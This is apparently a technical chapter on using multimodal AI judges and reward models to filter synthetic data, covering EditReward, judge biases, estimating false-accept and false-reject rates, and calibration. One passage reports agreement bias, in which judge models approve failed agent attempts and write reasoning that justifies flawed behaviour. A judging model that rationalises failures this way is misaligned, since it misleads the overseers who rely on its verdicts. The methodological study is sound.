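EditReward is a useful test of whether specialised training beats general ability. Wu and colleagues collected 9,557 editing instructions with source images and used six models to generate 12 edits for each. Trained annotators scored seven of the 12 on two four-point scales, one for following the instruction and one for visual quality. The scores yielded more than 200,000 preference pairs.

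The annotators agreed more on how well an edit followed instructions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67) than on its quality (0.60). An alpha of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. EditReward therefore predicts a bell curve for each scale instead of a single number, and a wider curve means more uncertainty. When two edits tie overall but each scores higher on one scale, the pair appears in the training data twice, with opposite labels.

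Training on pairs proved much better than training on the scores themselves. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model, the pairwise version reached 64.0% on GenAI-Bench, a public test of edits, compared with 49.6% for a version that learned to predict absolute scores. The untrained base model got 40.5%. (Random answers get about 26% on this test, not 50%, presumably because it includes ties.)

EditReward outperforms general models on some tests but not others. Its best version scored 65.7% on GenAI-Bench, against 59.6% for GPT-5, and 63.6% on AURORA-Bench, against 47.3% for GPT-5. On ImagenHub, which measures rank correlation with human scores, EditReward reached about 0.36, compared with 0.41 for GPT-5 and 0.42 between human raters. On Wu and colleagues' own benchmark, it scored 38.4%, only slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash at 38.0% and GPT-5 at 37.8%. These scores are low partly because a ranking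 of three or four edits counts as correct only if every pair is in the right order. Both general models scored higher than EditReward on the benchmark's simple pairs.

Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5, a general model, clearly outperformed EditReward on edits of single images, scoring 74.3% to EditReward's 67.2%. EditReward still outperformed its base model (57.8%) and roughly matched the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B (66.4%).

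A plausible explanation is that trained reward models lose accuracy when they judge output from generators newer than those in their training data, as Hu and colleagues suggest. HPSv3 fits this pattern. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, it gets 76.9% on the HPSv3 project's own test set, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Hu and colleagues' image-generation pairs, it gets 60.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 75.1%.

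Wu and colleagues also used EditReward as a filter. They scored 46,000 examples and fine-tuned the image-editing model Step1X-Edit on the 20,000 highest-scoring ones. They then had GPT-4o grade the results out of 10 on GEdit-Bench, an image-editing benchmark.

| Training data | English instructions | Chinese instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 6.44 | 6.98 |
| All 46,000 examples | 6.78 | 6.58 |
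| Best 20,000 examples | 7.09 | 7.00 |

Training on the filtered set gave better results than training on the full set in both languages. With Chinese instructions, however, the full set made the model worse, and the filtered set hardly improved it. The reported results don't include a model trained on 20,000 randomly chosen examples, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from selection and how much from using less data. The filter may also have favoured edits similar to those in the test, because 606 of the instructions behind EditReward's own data came from GEdit-Bench.

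### Making judges cheaper

Collecting human preferences is the main expense in training a reward model, but a model can generate some of the preference data itself. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) constructs pairs of responses so that the better one is known in advance. For questions with a definite answer, the model responds many times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. For open-ended tasks such as captioning, the model writes a response and then a copy with a deliberate error, such as a changed colour or number.

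The model then judges these pairs and explains its verdicts. The method keeps only the explanations that end in the expected choice, trains the model on them and repeats the process. This raised an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 judge from 38% to 51% on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 comparisons. The trained judge often did better than the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

Majority-vote labels fail when a model misreads the same axis every time, because the judge learns to prefer the wrong answer. Labels made by inserting deliberate errors avoid this problem, but they cover only errors that the model can think of. A judge that learns to spot a changed colour may still miss a line that the generator traced to the wrong month.

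VERITAS, the pipeline by Xu and colleagues that grades and rewrites answers, puts more work into each label. The image tagger RAM++ lists what is visible, and the text reader PP-OCRv4 extracts any writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro use this evidence to grade the answers and explain their grades. A statistical rule combines the grades into targets for a small critic, which is trained with GRPO. Xu and colleagues report that the critic comes close to the large judges at a much lower cost. The critic will also tend to inherit any error that the three judges share.

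A committee of different models should help more than repeated votes from one model. Hu and colleagues asked judges for up to nine verdicts on each pair and took the majority. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 71.3% to 72.5% accuracy, and the Qwen3-VL models did not improve at all. If each of nine verdicts had an independent 71.3% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 92% of the time, so the judge evidently repeats its mistakes on the same pairs. Other models and tools also make errors, but these are more likely to be on different items.

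Developers can also speed up scoring. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model with 4 billion parameters that scores all N responses to a prompt together in one pass, up to N times faster than scoring them one by one. The model suits reinforcement learning that uses groups of answers to each prompt but, as with other models that output only numbers, its output doesn't include reasons for the scores.

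### Systematic errors and how to test for them

It is hard to tell from a judge's average accuracy which items it gets wrong. In the reasoning task, Hu and colleagues compared text-only responses with responses that also contained images, such as sketches. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the better response included an image and 38.9% of the time when the better response was text alone. Even Gemini 3 Pro had a gap of 17.9 points. A filter with this bias would favor responses with sketches for the training set, whether or not the sketches helped.

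Order has a similar effect, because many judges tend to favour the first response. Presenting each pair twice with the order switched, as Hu and colleagues do, tests for this bias. A judge that always picks the first response then scores exactly 50%. Yasunaga and colleagues shuffled the order once, which balances the benchmark as a whole but doesn't show whether a judge would change its verdict on a given pair.

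Length and detail can also sway a judge. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether judges favour longer answers and whether they find errors in the steps of an explanation. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines informativeness bias, in which a judge prefers the answer that offers more information without properly checking it against the image. Its remedy, BIRCH, has the model first write a reference answer and then compare the candidates with it.

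A developer can test whether a judge ignores the image by removing it, or swapping in an unrelated one, and counting how many verdicts stay the same. Some should stay the same, since a response that contradicts itself is wrong whatever the image shows. But if the judge still prefers "July" to "August" when the chart is missing, the preference must come from the text. The experiment by Cai and colleagues tests for the same weakness by changing only the explanation.

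Judges may also favour output from related models, either because the style is familiar or because both models make the same mistakes. Benchmark averages cannot rule this out. The benchmark by Hu and colleagues, for example, includes images from Google's and OpenAI's generators, and the leading judges come from the same two companies. To test for this bias, a developer can take human-labelled pairs of responses and compare how often the judge wrongly prefers a related model's response with how often it wrongly prefers an unrelated model's. Counting wins is not enough, because the related model may be better.

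Agreement bias is the most direct threat to a filter because it makes a judge approve failures. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) studies this bias in multimodal models that check the behaviour of agents. The judge receives a task and a record of an attempt, such as screenshots and actions, and decides whether the attempt succeeded. Judges strongly tended to favour whatever was in their input, and often wrote reasoning that justified flawed behaviour.

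Agreement bias raises the false-accept rate ψ. A judge that approves 95% of successful attempts and 60% of failed ones looks excellent when tested only on successes. But if half of the attempts fail, only 61% of the ones it accepts are successful.

The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose, self-grounded verification, uses the same model in two steps:

1. The model receives the task without the attempt and describes what successful completion normally involves.
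2. The model receives the attempt together with its own description, and judges the attempt against it.

The order matters because the model sets its standard before the attempt can influence it. Andrade and colleagues tested the method on web navigation, desktop software and simulated robot tasks, and report gains of up to 20 percentage points in accuracy and failure detection. Using the improved judges to supervise agents as they worked also raised the agents' success rates.

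For the electricity chart, the judge would first describe how to find the widest gap, before seeing "July" and the argument for it. This is an extrapolation from multi-step tasks to a single answer. It should help a judge that can read the chart but accepts the answer's description of it, and will do little for one that misreads the lines.

### Matching the verifier to the task

Similarity scores suit a first pass over a very large pool of images and captions, to remove captions that have little to do with their images. Experiments on web data by Fang and colleagues show that a well-trained CLIP filter can do this. Similarity scores are unsuitable for choosing between two detailed captions or checking an answer about a chart.

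For charts drawn from code, the code can settle questions about the data, and a text reader and a prompted judge complement each other in checking the image. Photographs have no such code, so a detector or tagger independent of the judge is more valuable for them.

For a task with few labels or changing criteria, the best starting point is a strong prompted judge with written criteria, which take little extra effort to write. A specialised reward model becomes a good option when the volume is large, the task is stable and recent human preferences are available. EditReward's record suggests that developers should collect new preferences when the generator changes. RubricRM is an intermediate option. It is slightly more accurate than GPT-5 and small enough to run in-house, but it compares pairs and does not by itself determine whether either image is good enough.

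In reinforcement learning, a reward model's speed and the spread of its scores matter along with its accuracy. Bai and colleagues trained the same image editor once with their 9-billion-parameter verifier and once with EditScore, a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The editor's score on one editing benchmark rose from 4.30 to 4.52 with the verifier and to 4.51 with EditScore. By training step 300, the spread of reward scores within each group had shrunk by 15% with the verifier and by 51% with EditScore. GRPO learns from score differences within a group, so a narrow spread leaves it little to learn from.

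Video is the hardest case for all of these options. *You Only Judge Once* reports that its strongest model picked the best of four video responses 50.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A verifier this accurate can help rank candidates, but a developer who relied on its first choice would keep the wrong response about half the time.

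## Measuring error rates and calibration

Whichever verifier a developer chooses, measuring φ and ψ on the data it will actually filter requires people to label some of that data.

### Drawing the sample

The labelled sample has to include items that the verifier rejected. Accepted items are enough to estimate precision, but φ also depends on how many good items the verifier rejected, and ψ depends on how many bad items it rejected.

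Suppose a generator produces 100,000 chart questions and the verifier accepts 66,000. People then label random samples of 200 accepted and 200 rejected questions.

| | Items in the pool | Labelled | Good | Bad | Pool items per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 66,000 | 200 | 164 | 36 | 330 |
| Rejected | 34,000 | 200 | 35 | 165 | 170 |

The raw counts give φ = 164/199, or 82%, and ψ = 36/201, or 18%. These rates are misleading because rejected items make up half of the sample but only a third of the pool. Weighting each label by the number of pool items it represents corrects this. By this estimate, the pool has about 54,120 good items that passed and 5,950 that didn't, so φ is about 90%. It has about 11,880 bad items that passed and 28,050 that didn't, so ψ is about 30%.

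The same weighting works for any division of the pool, as long as every part is randomly sampled. Dividing by task as well as by verdict helps with rare tasks. If two-axis charts make up 2% of the pool, a simple random sample of 400 will contain about eight of them, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. Dividing by confidence makes it possible to collect enough labels at every confidence level to check calibration.

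If a pipeline has several filters in a row, the sample used to test each one should come from the items that reach it. A developer who uses labels to improve the judge's prompt can't also use them to measure the judge's accuracy, because the prompt now fits those items. The simplest solution is to split the labelled items into a development set and a test set at the start, keeping all questions about one image in the same set.

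### When labellers disagree

At least two people should label each item independently, without seeing the verifier's verdict or reasons, because a persuasive explanation could sway them as it does model judges. A third person can settle disagreements, but the developer should still report how often the first two agreed, separately for each task. Krippendorff's alpha, which Wu and colleagues used for their image-editing annotators, adjusts the agreement rate for chance.

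Even a few wrong labels can badly distort the measured ψ when most items are good. Suppose 10% of items are bad, the verifier has φ = 0.95 and ψ = 0.1, and the labellers mislabel 5% of items at random. They will call 14% of the items bad, but almost a third of those are good items with a wrong label, and the verifier rightly accepts most of them. The measured ψ is then about 0.37 instead of 0.1. It is therefore worth rechecking the items that the verifier accepted and the labellers called bad before concluding that the verifier is poor.

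Most statistical methods in this area treat the human label as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that labellers agree or that a fixed procedure resolves their disagreements. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) makes a similar assumption about expert labels and lists it as a limitation. When people often disagree, as with the quality of an edited image, a developer can calculate φ and ψ twice, once for all items and once for those with unanimous labels.

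### Intervals for φ, ψ and precision

Precision is a simple proportion of the accepted sample, here 164 out of 200, or 82%. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions because it never goes below 0 or above 1 and works reasonably well in small samples. For an observed share s among n labels, it is

[s + z²/(2n) ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For this example, it runs from 76% to 87%.

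The estimates of φ and ψ combine two samples with different weights, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. A bootstrap can estimate their intervals instead. It draws 200 accepted and 200 rejected items at random from the labelled ones, with replacement, recalculates φ and ψ, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity form its interval. A standard approximation for these counts gives 87% to 93% for φ and 24% to 36% for ψ.

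A small sample of bad items also can't establish that ψ is very low. If a verifier accepts none of 50 randomly chosen bad items, the Wilson interval for ψ still reaches 7%. Handling a generator that is wrong 95% of the time requires a ψ below about 5%, so this result doesn't show that the verifier can do it.

These calculations assume that the labels are independent. Ten questions about one badly drawn chart may all fail for the same reason and provide little more evidence than one question. The bootstrap should then draw whole charts instead of single questions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, similarly resamples the 82 papers instead of individual pairs of review items, and simulates new values for the judge's error rates in each of 10,000 rounds.

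### Estimating a pool's quality from the verdicts

The share of accepted items can be a biased estimate of the share that is good, though a developer might want to use it because verdicts are inexpensive. In the chart example, 66% of the items pass although only 60% are good. Lee and colleagues show that, with the same φ of 0.9 and ψ of 0.3, the pass rate is too high whenever fewer than 75% of the items are good and too low whenever more are.

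The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, removes this bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the formula for coverage, (1 − p)φ + pψ, for the share of good items:

1 − p = (coverage − ψ) / (φ − ψ)

In the chart example, this is (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 60%. The smaller φ − ψ is, the more the formula magnifies errors in the measured coverage. A one-point error becomes 1.7 points in the result when φ − ψ is 0.6, and 5 points when it is 0.2. If φ equals ψ, the verdicts carry no information and the formula is undefined.

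φ and ψ are themselves estimates, and Lee and colleagues include their uncertainty. In the symbols used here, the approximate variance is

[c(1 − c)/n + p²ψ(1 − ψ)/m_bad + (1 − p)²φ(1 − φ)/m_good] / (φ − ψ)²

where c is coverage, n is the number of items with a verdict, and m_bad and m_good are the numbers of bad and good items that people labelled. The first term vanishes when there are very many verdicts, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) stresses the same point about the denominator, which makes the variance grow rapidly as the judge gets weaker.

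The formula can also guide how to divide the labelling work. If φ = 0.9, ψ = 0.3 and only 30% of the pool is good, the best split is about three and a half times as many bad items as good ones. Lee and colleagues propose a pilot with about ten of each to find the right ratio. They also report that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide, but their example has a coverage of 30%, equal to ψ, so the estimated share of good items is zero and about half the interval is cut off because a share can't be negative. Even then, their formula gives a width of 0.13 with 100 good and 100 bad items, so the 200 may mean 200 of each.

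*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so its false positive rate ψ was 3.2%, with a Wilson interval from 1% to 9%. If such a judge called 5% of the pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%, but if ψ were at the top of its interval, false positives could account for the entire 5%. The paper notes that the correction assumes the same error rates for all pairs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version that lets the judge's performance vary between groups of outputs.

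Prediction-powered inference is a different approach. It takes the pass rate on the unlabelled items and adds the difference between the human and automatic results on the labelled ones:

estimate = share accepted (unlabelled) + [share good − share accepted] (labelled)

Suppose the verifier accepts 66% of the unlabelled items. On a random sample of 200, it accepts 67% and people judge 61% to be good. The estimated share of good items is then 66 + (61 − 67), or 60%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) also describes a version that gives the verifier's verdicts less weight if they correlate only weakly with the human labels. With the best weight, this version never does worse than the human labels alone.

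The following table compares the methods for the chart example, assuming 200 randomly chosen items with human labels and an unlimited number of verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin of error for the share of good items |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±5.3 points |

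The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the verifier. It uses the labels only to estimate φ and ψ, and doesn't use the share of labelled items that were good, which is direct evidence about the pool. Its advantage is that it can be applied to a later batch with a different share of good items. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when that share changes, while competing methods may not. But φ and ψ must stay the same, and they probably won't if the new batch contains harder charts.

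*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* compared prediction-powered inference with an alternative called DSL on four collections of short texts. On average, both came closer to the reference result than a small set of expert labels did. DSL usually did better, but its performance varied more between datasets.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half, however many verdicts are available. With unlimited verdicts, the labels are worth

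1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. In the chart example, ρ² is about 0.385, so 200 labels are worth about 325. The verifier agrees with people on 82% of the items, much more than the generator's 60% accuracy, but it still saves less than half the labels.

A verifier with φ = 0.95 and ψ = 0.1 on the same pool would save about 73%. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations, savings exceeded half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A developer who filters a small model's output with a large one may see such savings, but self-verification is unlikely to produce them. The savings apply to estimates of the pool's average quality. The developer still has to estimate φ and ψ from the labelled items, because additional verdicts don't show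 how often the verifier is wrong.

### Comparing generators by their pass rates

Comparing generators by how much of their output passes the filter is risky. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's MMLU answers, 84% of which were correct, to grade Claude Sonnet and a series of fictitious models, which they made by correcting more and more of Claude's mistakes. GPT-4's grades put the models in the wrong order. When a better model corrects a mistake that the judge also makes, the judge counts the correction as an error.

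A verifier can agree with people often and still filter nothing. If 90% of a generator's items are good, a verifier that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Dorner and colleagues show that a verifier with agreement rate r can give a pass rate that is too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. At 95% agreement, two generators' pass rates must therefore differ by more than 10 percentage points for their order to be certain.

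*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that correcting two generators' pass rates with the same φ and ψ can make the comparison worse. Suppose both generators are right 60% of the time and φ is 0.9 for both, but ψ is 0.3 for the first and 0.4 for the second, whose mistakes are harder to spot. Their pass rates are 66% and 70%. If the developer corrects both with the first generator's error rates, the results are 60% and 67%, which widens the false difference from 4 points to almost 7. To avoid this, the developer needs a separate labelled sample for each generator to estimate its φ and ψ.

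### Checking whether confidence can be trusted

The error rates so far describe accept-or-reject verdicts. If the verifier also gives each item a probability of being good, the labelled sample can be used to check whether these probabilities are right.

A reliability diagram shows whether a verifier is calibrated. The developer sorts the items into groups by confidence and plots each group's mean confidence on the horizontal axis against its share of good items on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated verifier lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal show overconfidence.

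Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of items in each group:

ECE = Σ (items in group / all items) × |share good − mean confidence|

For example, suppose people label 400 items in four equal groups.

| Mean confidence | Good items | Gap | 95% Wilson interval for the share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 55 of 100 | 0.05 | 45% to 64% |
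| 0.75 | 65 of 100 | 0.10 | 55% to 74% |
| 0.90 | 75 of 100 | 0.15 | 66% to 82% |
| 0.98 | 85 of 100 | 0.13 | 77% to 91% |

The ECE is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.13)/4 = 0.1075. All four groups are overconfident, but the gap in the first could easily be due to chance, since 0.60 lies well inside the interval.

The last group matters most because a filter would keep those items first. The labels show that 98% confidence is too high, but the error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 23%. Among a million items with this confidence, that would be between 90,000 and 230,000 errors. Halving the width of this interval would take about 400 labels in this group alone.

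ECE depends on how the developer groups the items, and chance makes it positive even when calibration is perfect. With 100 items in each of these four groups, a perfectly calibrated verifier would have an average ECE of about 0.027, and smaller groups would raise this. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a group. If a verifier gives 90% confidence to equal numbers of bar charts and two-axis charts, and 99% of the bar charts and 81% of the two-axis charts are good, its ECE is zero although its confidence is wrong for both types. Calibration therefore needs checking by task, just like φ and ψ.

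The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average squared difference between each item's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a good item and 0 for a bad one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A bad item that received a confidence of 0.98 adds about 0.96 to the sum of squared errors, while one that received 0.60 adds 0.36. If every item in the example has its group's mean confidence, the Brier score is about 0.2105.

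### Calibration is separate from ranking

A second verifier might give all 400 items a confidence of 0.70, the overall share of good items. Its ECE is zero, but its scores don't separate good items from bad ones. The overconfident verifier is more useful because 85% of the items in its top group are good, as are 80% of those in its top two groups combined, compared with 70% of a random selection.

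The second verifier's Brier score is 0.21, almost the same as the first one's 0.2105. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate good items from bad, and the first verifier's advantage in one almost exactly offsets its disadvantage in the other. The Brier score alone therefore doesn't show which verifier would make the better filter.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common measure of ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing and constant confidence both score 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. The overconfident verifier in the example scores about 0.65.

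A verifier can rank items perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose half the items are bad, and a verifier gives 0.99 to every good item and 0.90 to every bad one. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is about 0.46. A developer who treated the scores as probabilities and kept everything above 0.85 would keep all the bad items. After checking some labels, the developer could instead set the threshold between 0.90 and 0.99 and separate the two groups completely.

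### Multimodal judges of reasoning steps

*ConfProBench*, a benchmark by Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025), tests the confidence of multimodal judges. It contains 1,200 science and mathematics problems from middle-school to competition level, 985 of which include at least one image. The judge receives a problem, its correct final answer and a student model's solution. For each step, it outputs the probability that the step is correct. If the probability is below 0.5, the step counts as rejected, and the confidence in that verdict is 1 minus the probability.

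The table shows six of the 14 judges. Macro F1 measures how well a judge classifies steps, with correct and incorrect steps counting equally. The last two columns show how much lower a judge's average stated probability is for incorrect steps than for correct ones. The first of these columns averages over seven types of error, and the second covers only errors in reading the image.

| Judge | ECE | Macro F1 | Drop, all error types | Drop, visual errors |
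|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.019 | 78.1 | 31 points | 22 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 81.7 | 48 points | 49 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.075 | 67.1 | 16 points | 8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.076 | 80.9 | 39 points | 41 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.123 | 68.3 | 20 points | 9 points |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.452 | 38.3 | 7 points | 7 points |

GPT-4o has the best calibration of the 14 judges, but Gemini 2.5 Flash separates correct steps from incorrect ones much more clearly. Gemini looks like the better choice for a filter that only needs to rank steps. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model has a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the 32-billion-parameter one, so larger models are not always better calibrated.

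For 13 of the 14 judges, the probability drops less for visual errors than for reasoning errors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's probability drops by 28 points for a reasoning error but by only 9 for an error in reading the image. This is worrying for anyone who filters charts, because a reasonable overall ECE could hide very poorly calibrated confidence on errors that only the image can reveal.

Zhou and colleagues also reworded the steps or altered the images without changing their meaning, for example by rotating an image or adding noise. Confidence changed by more than 0.01 for 16% to 62% of the steps, depending on the judge. It changed by more than 0.2 for 7% of the steps with GPT-4o and 9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash without its reasoning mode, but only 0.04% with Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A judge whose confidence depends little on the content would also be stable, so this stability doesn't prove that a judge is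 good.

The separate ECE values that *ConfProBench* reports for correct and incorrect steps are hard to interpret, because splitting steps by their true label can make even a perfectly calibrated judge look poorly calibrated. If a judge gives 90% confidence to 100 steps and 90 of them are correct, it is perfectly calibrated. Among the ten incorrect steps alone, its confidence is still 90% but its accuracy is zero. Zhou and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the much higher values for incorrect steps (0.77 to 0.92) that the judges are poorly calibrated on errors. The benchmark's combined calibration score also includes the comparison between correct and incorrect steps, so the overall ECE is the better guide.

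The results probably overstate how well the judges would filter synthetic data, because the judge is given the correct final answer, whereas a filter often has to determine whether the stored answer is right. The judges also date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures for particular models matter less than the differences between types of error.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

*ConfProBench* uses probabilities that the judge writes out. Confidence can also come from the model's internal probabilities for the possible answers. If the only options are A and B, and the model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, its confidence in A is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

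*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of confidence in seven multimodal models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It measured the models' confidence in their own answers, not in their verdicts on other answers, so the results apply most directly to verifiers that solve a question themselves and compare their answer with the stored one.

The table gives some of the results. MMBench and MMStar test general visual understanding, and MMMU-Pro has harder questions from many academic disciplines.

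| Model | Benchmark | Token ECE | Token AUROC | Stated ECE | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMBench | 0.044 | 0.90 | 0.376 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | MMBench | 0.076 | 0.91 | 0.060 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | MMStar | 0.284 | 0.74 | 0.217 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MMStar | 0.437 | 0.66 | 0.191 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMMU-Pro | 0.355 | 0.57 | 0.477 | 0.72 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | MMMU-Pro | 0.395 | 0.32 | 0.284 | 0.78 |

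On the three general benchmarks (MMBench, MMStar and ConBench), token probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence did for all seven models. But for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence had the lower ECE on all three, so the better choice for these two models depends on whether the developer needs to rank answers or to have a calibrated probability.

Harder questions can reverse the result. On MMMU-Pro, stated confidence ranked answers better than token probabilities for at least four of the five open models. InternVL2.5-4B's token AUROC of 0.32 is well below chance, so its wrong answers tended to have higher token probabilities than its right ones. A type of confidence that works on easy charts may not work on hard ones.

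Dang and colleagues ranked GPT-4o's answers on MMMU-Pro by the model's stated confidence and found that about 81% of the most confident answers were wrong, compared with about 67% of all answers. Keeping only the most confident answers would therefore have raised the error rate of the data.

The study's most extreme figure, a token ECE of 0.55 for GPT-4o on the diagram questions of AI2D, is probably an artefact. The precision–recall figures imply that GPT-4o answered only about 21% of the questions correctly, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 82% correctly. A mistake in matching answers to options seems more likely than GPT-4o scoring so low.

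### Evidence from text-only judges

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 text-only judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of a correct response and a subtly wrong one. Each judge chose the better response and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.118 for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was right 77% of the time, to 0.742 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o was right on half the pairs, no better than guessing, and had an ECE of 0.393.

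Some of the accuracies are suspiciously low. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of the pairs, although guessing should give 50%. Five other judges scored below 50%, though GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were only just below. Tian and colleagues don't explain the low scores, but unreadable responses may have counted as wrong, which would also inflate the ECE. The general finding of overconfidence doesn't depend on these judges, since GPT-4.1 was right 63% of the time and still had an ECE of 0.264.

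Tian and colleagues also prompted each judge ten times and used the share of votes for the winning response as the judge's confidence. Under this method, a judge that makes the same mistake all ten times gets a confidence of 100%. The method worsened calibration for nine of the 14 judges, raising their ECE. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy stayed at 64%, but its ECE rose from 0.180 to 0.345.

Some overconfident judges were still useful for selection. GPT-4.1 gave a confidence within ten points of either end of the scale on 38% of the pairs and was right on 83% of those, so its high confidence was useful even though it overstated its accuracy. Mistral-Nemo was that confident on 89% of the pairs but right on only 20% of those, so its high confidence was not useful.

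## Correcting a verifier's confidence

Developers can often correct an overconfident verifier's probabilities without changing the verifier. The simplest methods use labelled items to learn a rule that converts each probability into a more accurate one.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every confidence c by the same number, the temperature T:

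corrected confidence = σ(log(c / (1 − c)) / T)

As in the pairwise loss, σ turns any number into a probability. A T above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it towards 0% or 100%. The developer usually chooses the T that makes the observed labels most probable.

For the 400 labelled items from the overconfident verifier in the previous section, the best T is about 2.1. Rounding T to 2 simplifies the correction to taking the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1.

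Isotonic regression fits the step function that best matches the labels. It doesn't assume a formula, and requires only that the corrected confidence never fall as the original rises.

| Original confidence | Share good | After temperature scaling (T = 2) | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 65% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 85% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

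Temperature scaling lowers the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.1075 to about 0.01. Isotonic regression lowers it to zero, but only on the labels it was fitted to, which include chance variation. Both corrections need testing on other labels.

Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression can move a less confident item above a more confident one. Temperature scaling keeps the order exactly, but isotonic regression can create ties. For example, if 70% of the items at 0.75 had been good but only 64% of those at 0.90, it would have given both groups 0.67. If the developer breaks such ties with the original scores, a filter that keeps the top quarter of a batch keeps the same items after either correction. A filter with a fixed threshold of 0.9 would keep half the items before correction and none afterwards, so the developer has to reset the threshold.

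Temperature scaling also leaves a confidence of 50% unchanged, so it can't lower a confidence of 60% to 40%. Platt scaling can, because it adds a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them. It keeps confidences in the same order as long as the scale factor is positive, which it was for all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

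An extreme T is a sign that the confidence carries little information. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a best T of about 48 for one model's answers to medical questions. Scaling by this T squeezed stated confidences of 50% to 100% into a range of about 50% to 62%, but did not make the model better at picking out its correct answers.

Since these corrections can't improve the ranking, the choice of the original score matters. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores for text-only answers to maths questions. Probabilities averaged over the whole solution were better calibrated than those of the final answer alone. A model can give a wrong final answer a probability near 1 because that answer follows from an earlier mistake.

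### How many labels the simple corrections need

Temperature scaling needs the fewest labels because it fits only one number, the temperature T, but a small sample still leaves T uncertain. In the example above, 100 labels would put T between about 1.4 and 4, so an original confidence of 0.98 could become anything from 0.72 to 0.94. With 400 labels, the corrected confidence could range from about 0.80 to 0.91.

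Isotonic regression can fit many more shapes and usually needs more data. Ma and colleagues often found it effective with as few as 50 labels, but the number needed depended on how hard the questions were. One likely reason is that if the model is right 95% of the time, a sample of 50 contains only two or three wrong answers. By contrast, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) fitted both corrections on 12,000 to 15,000 examples.

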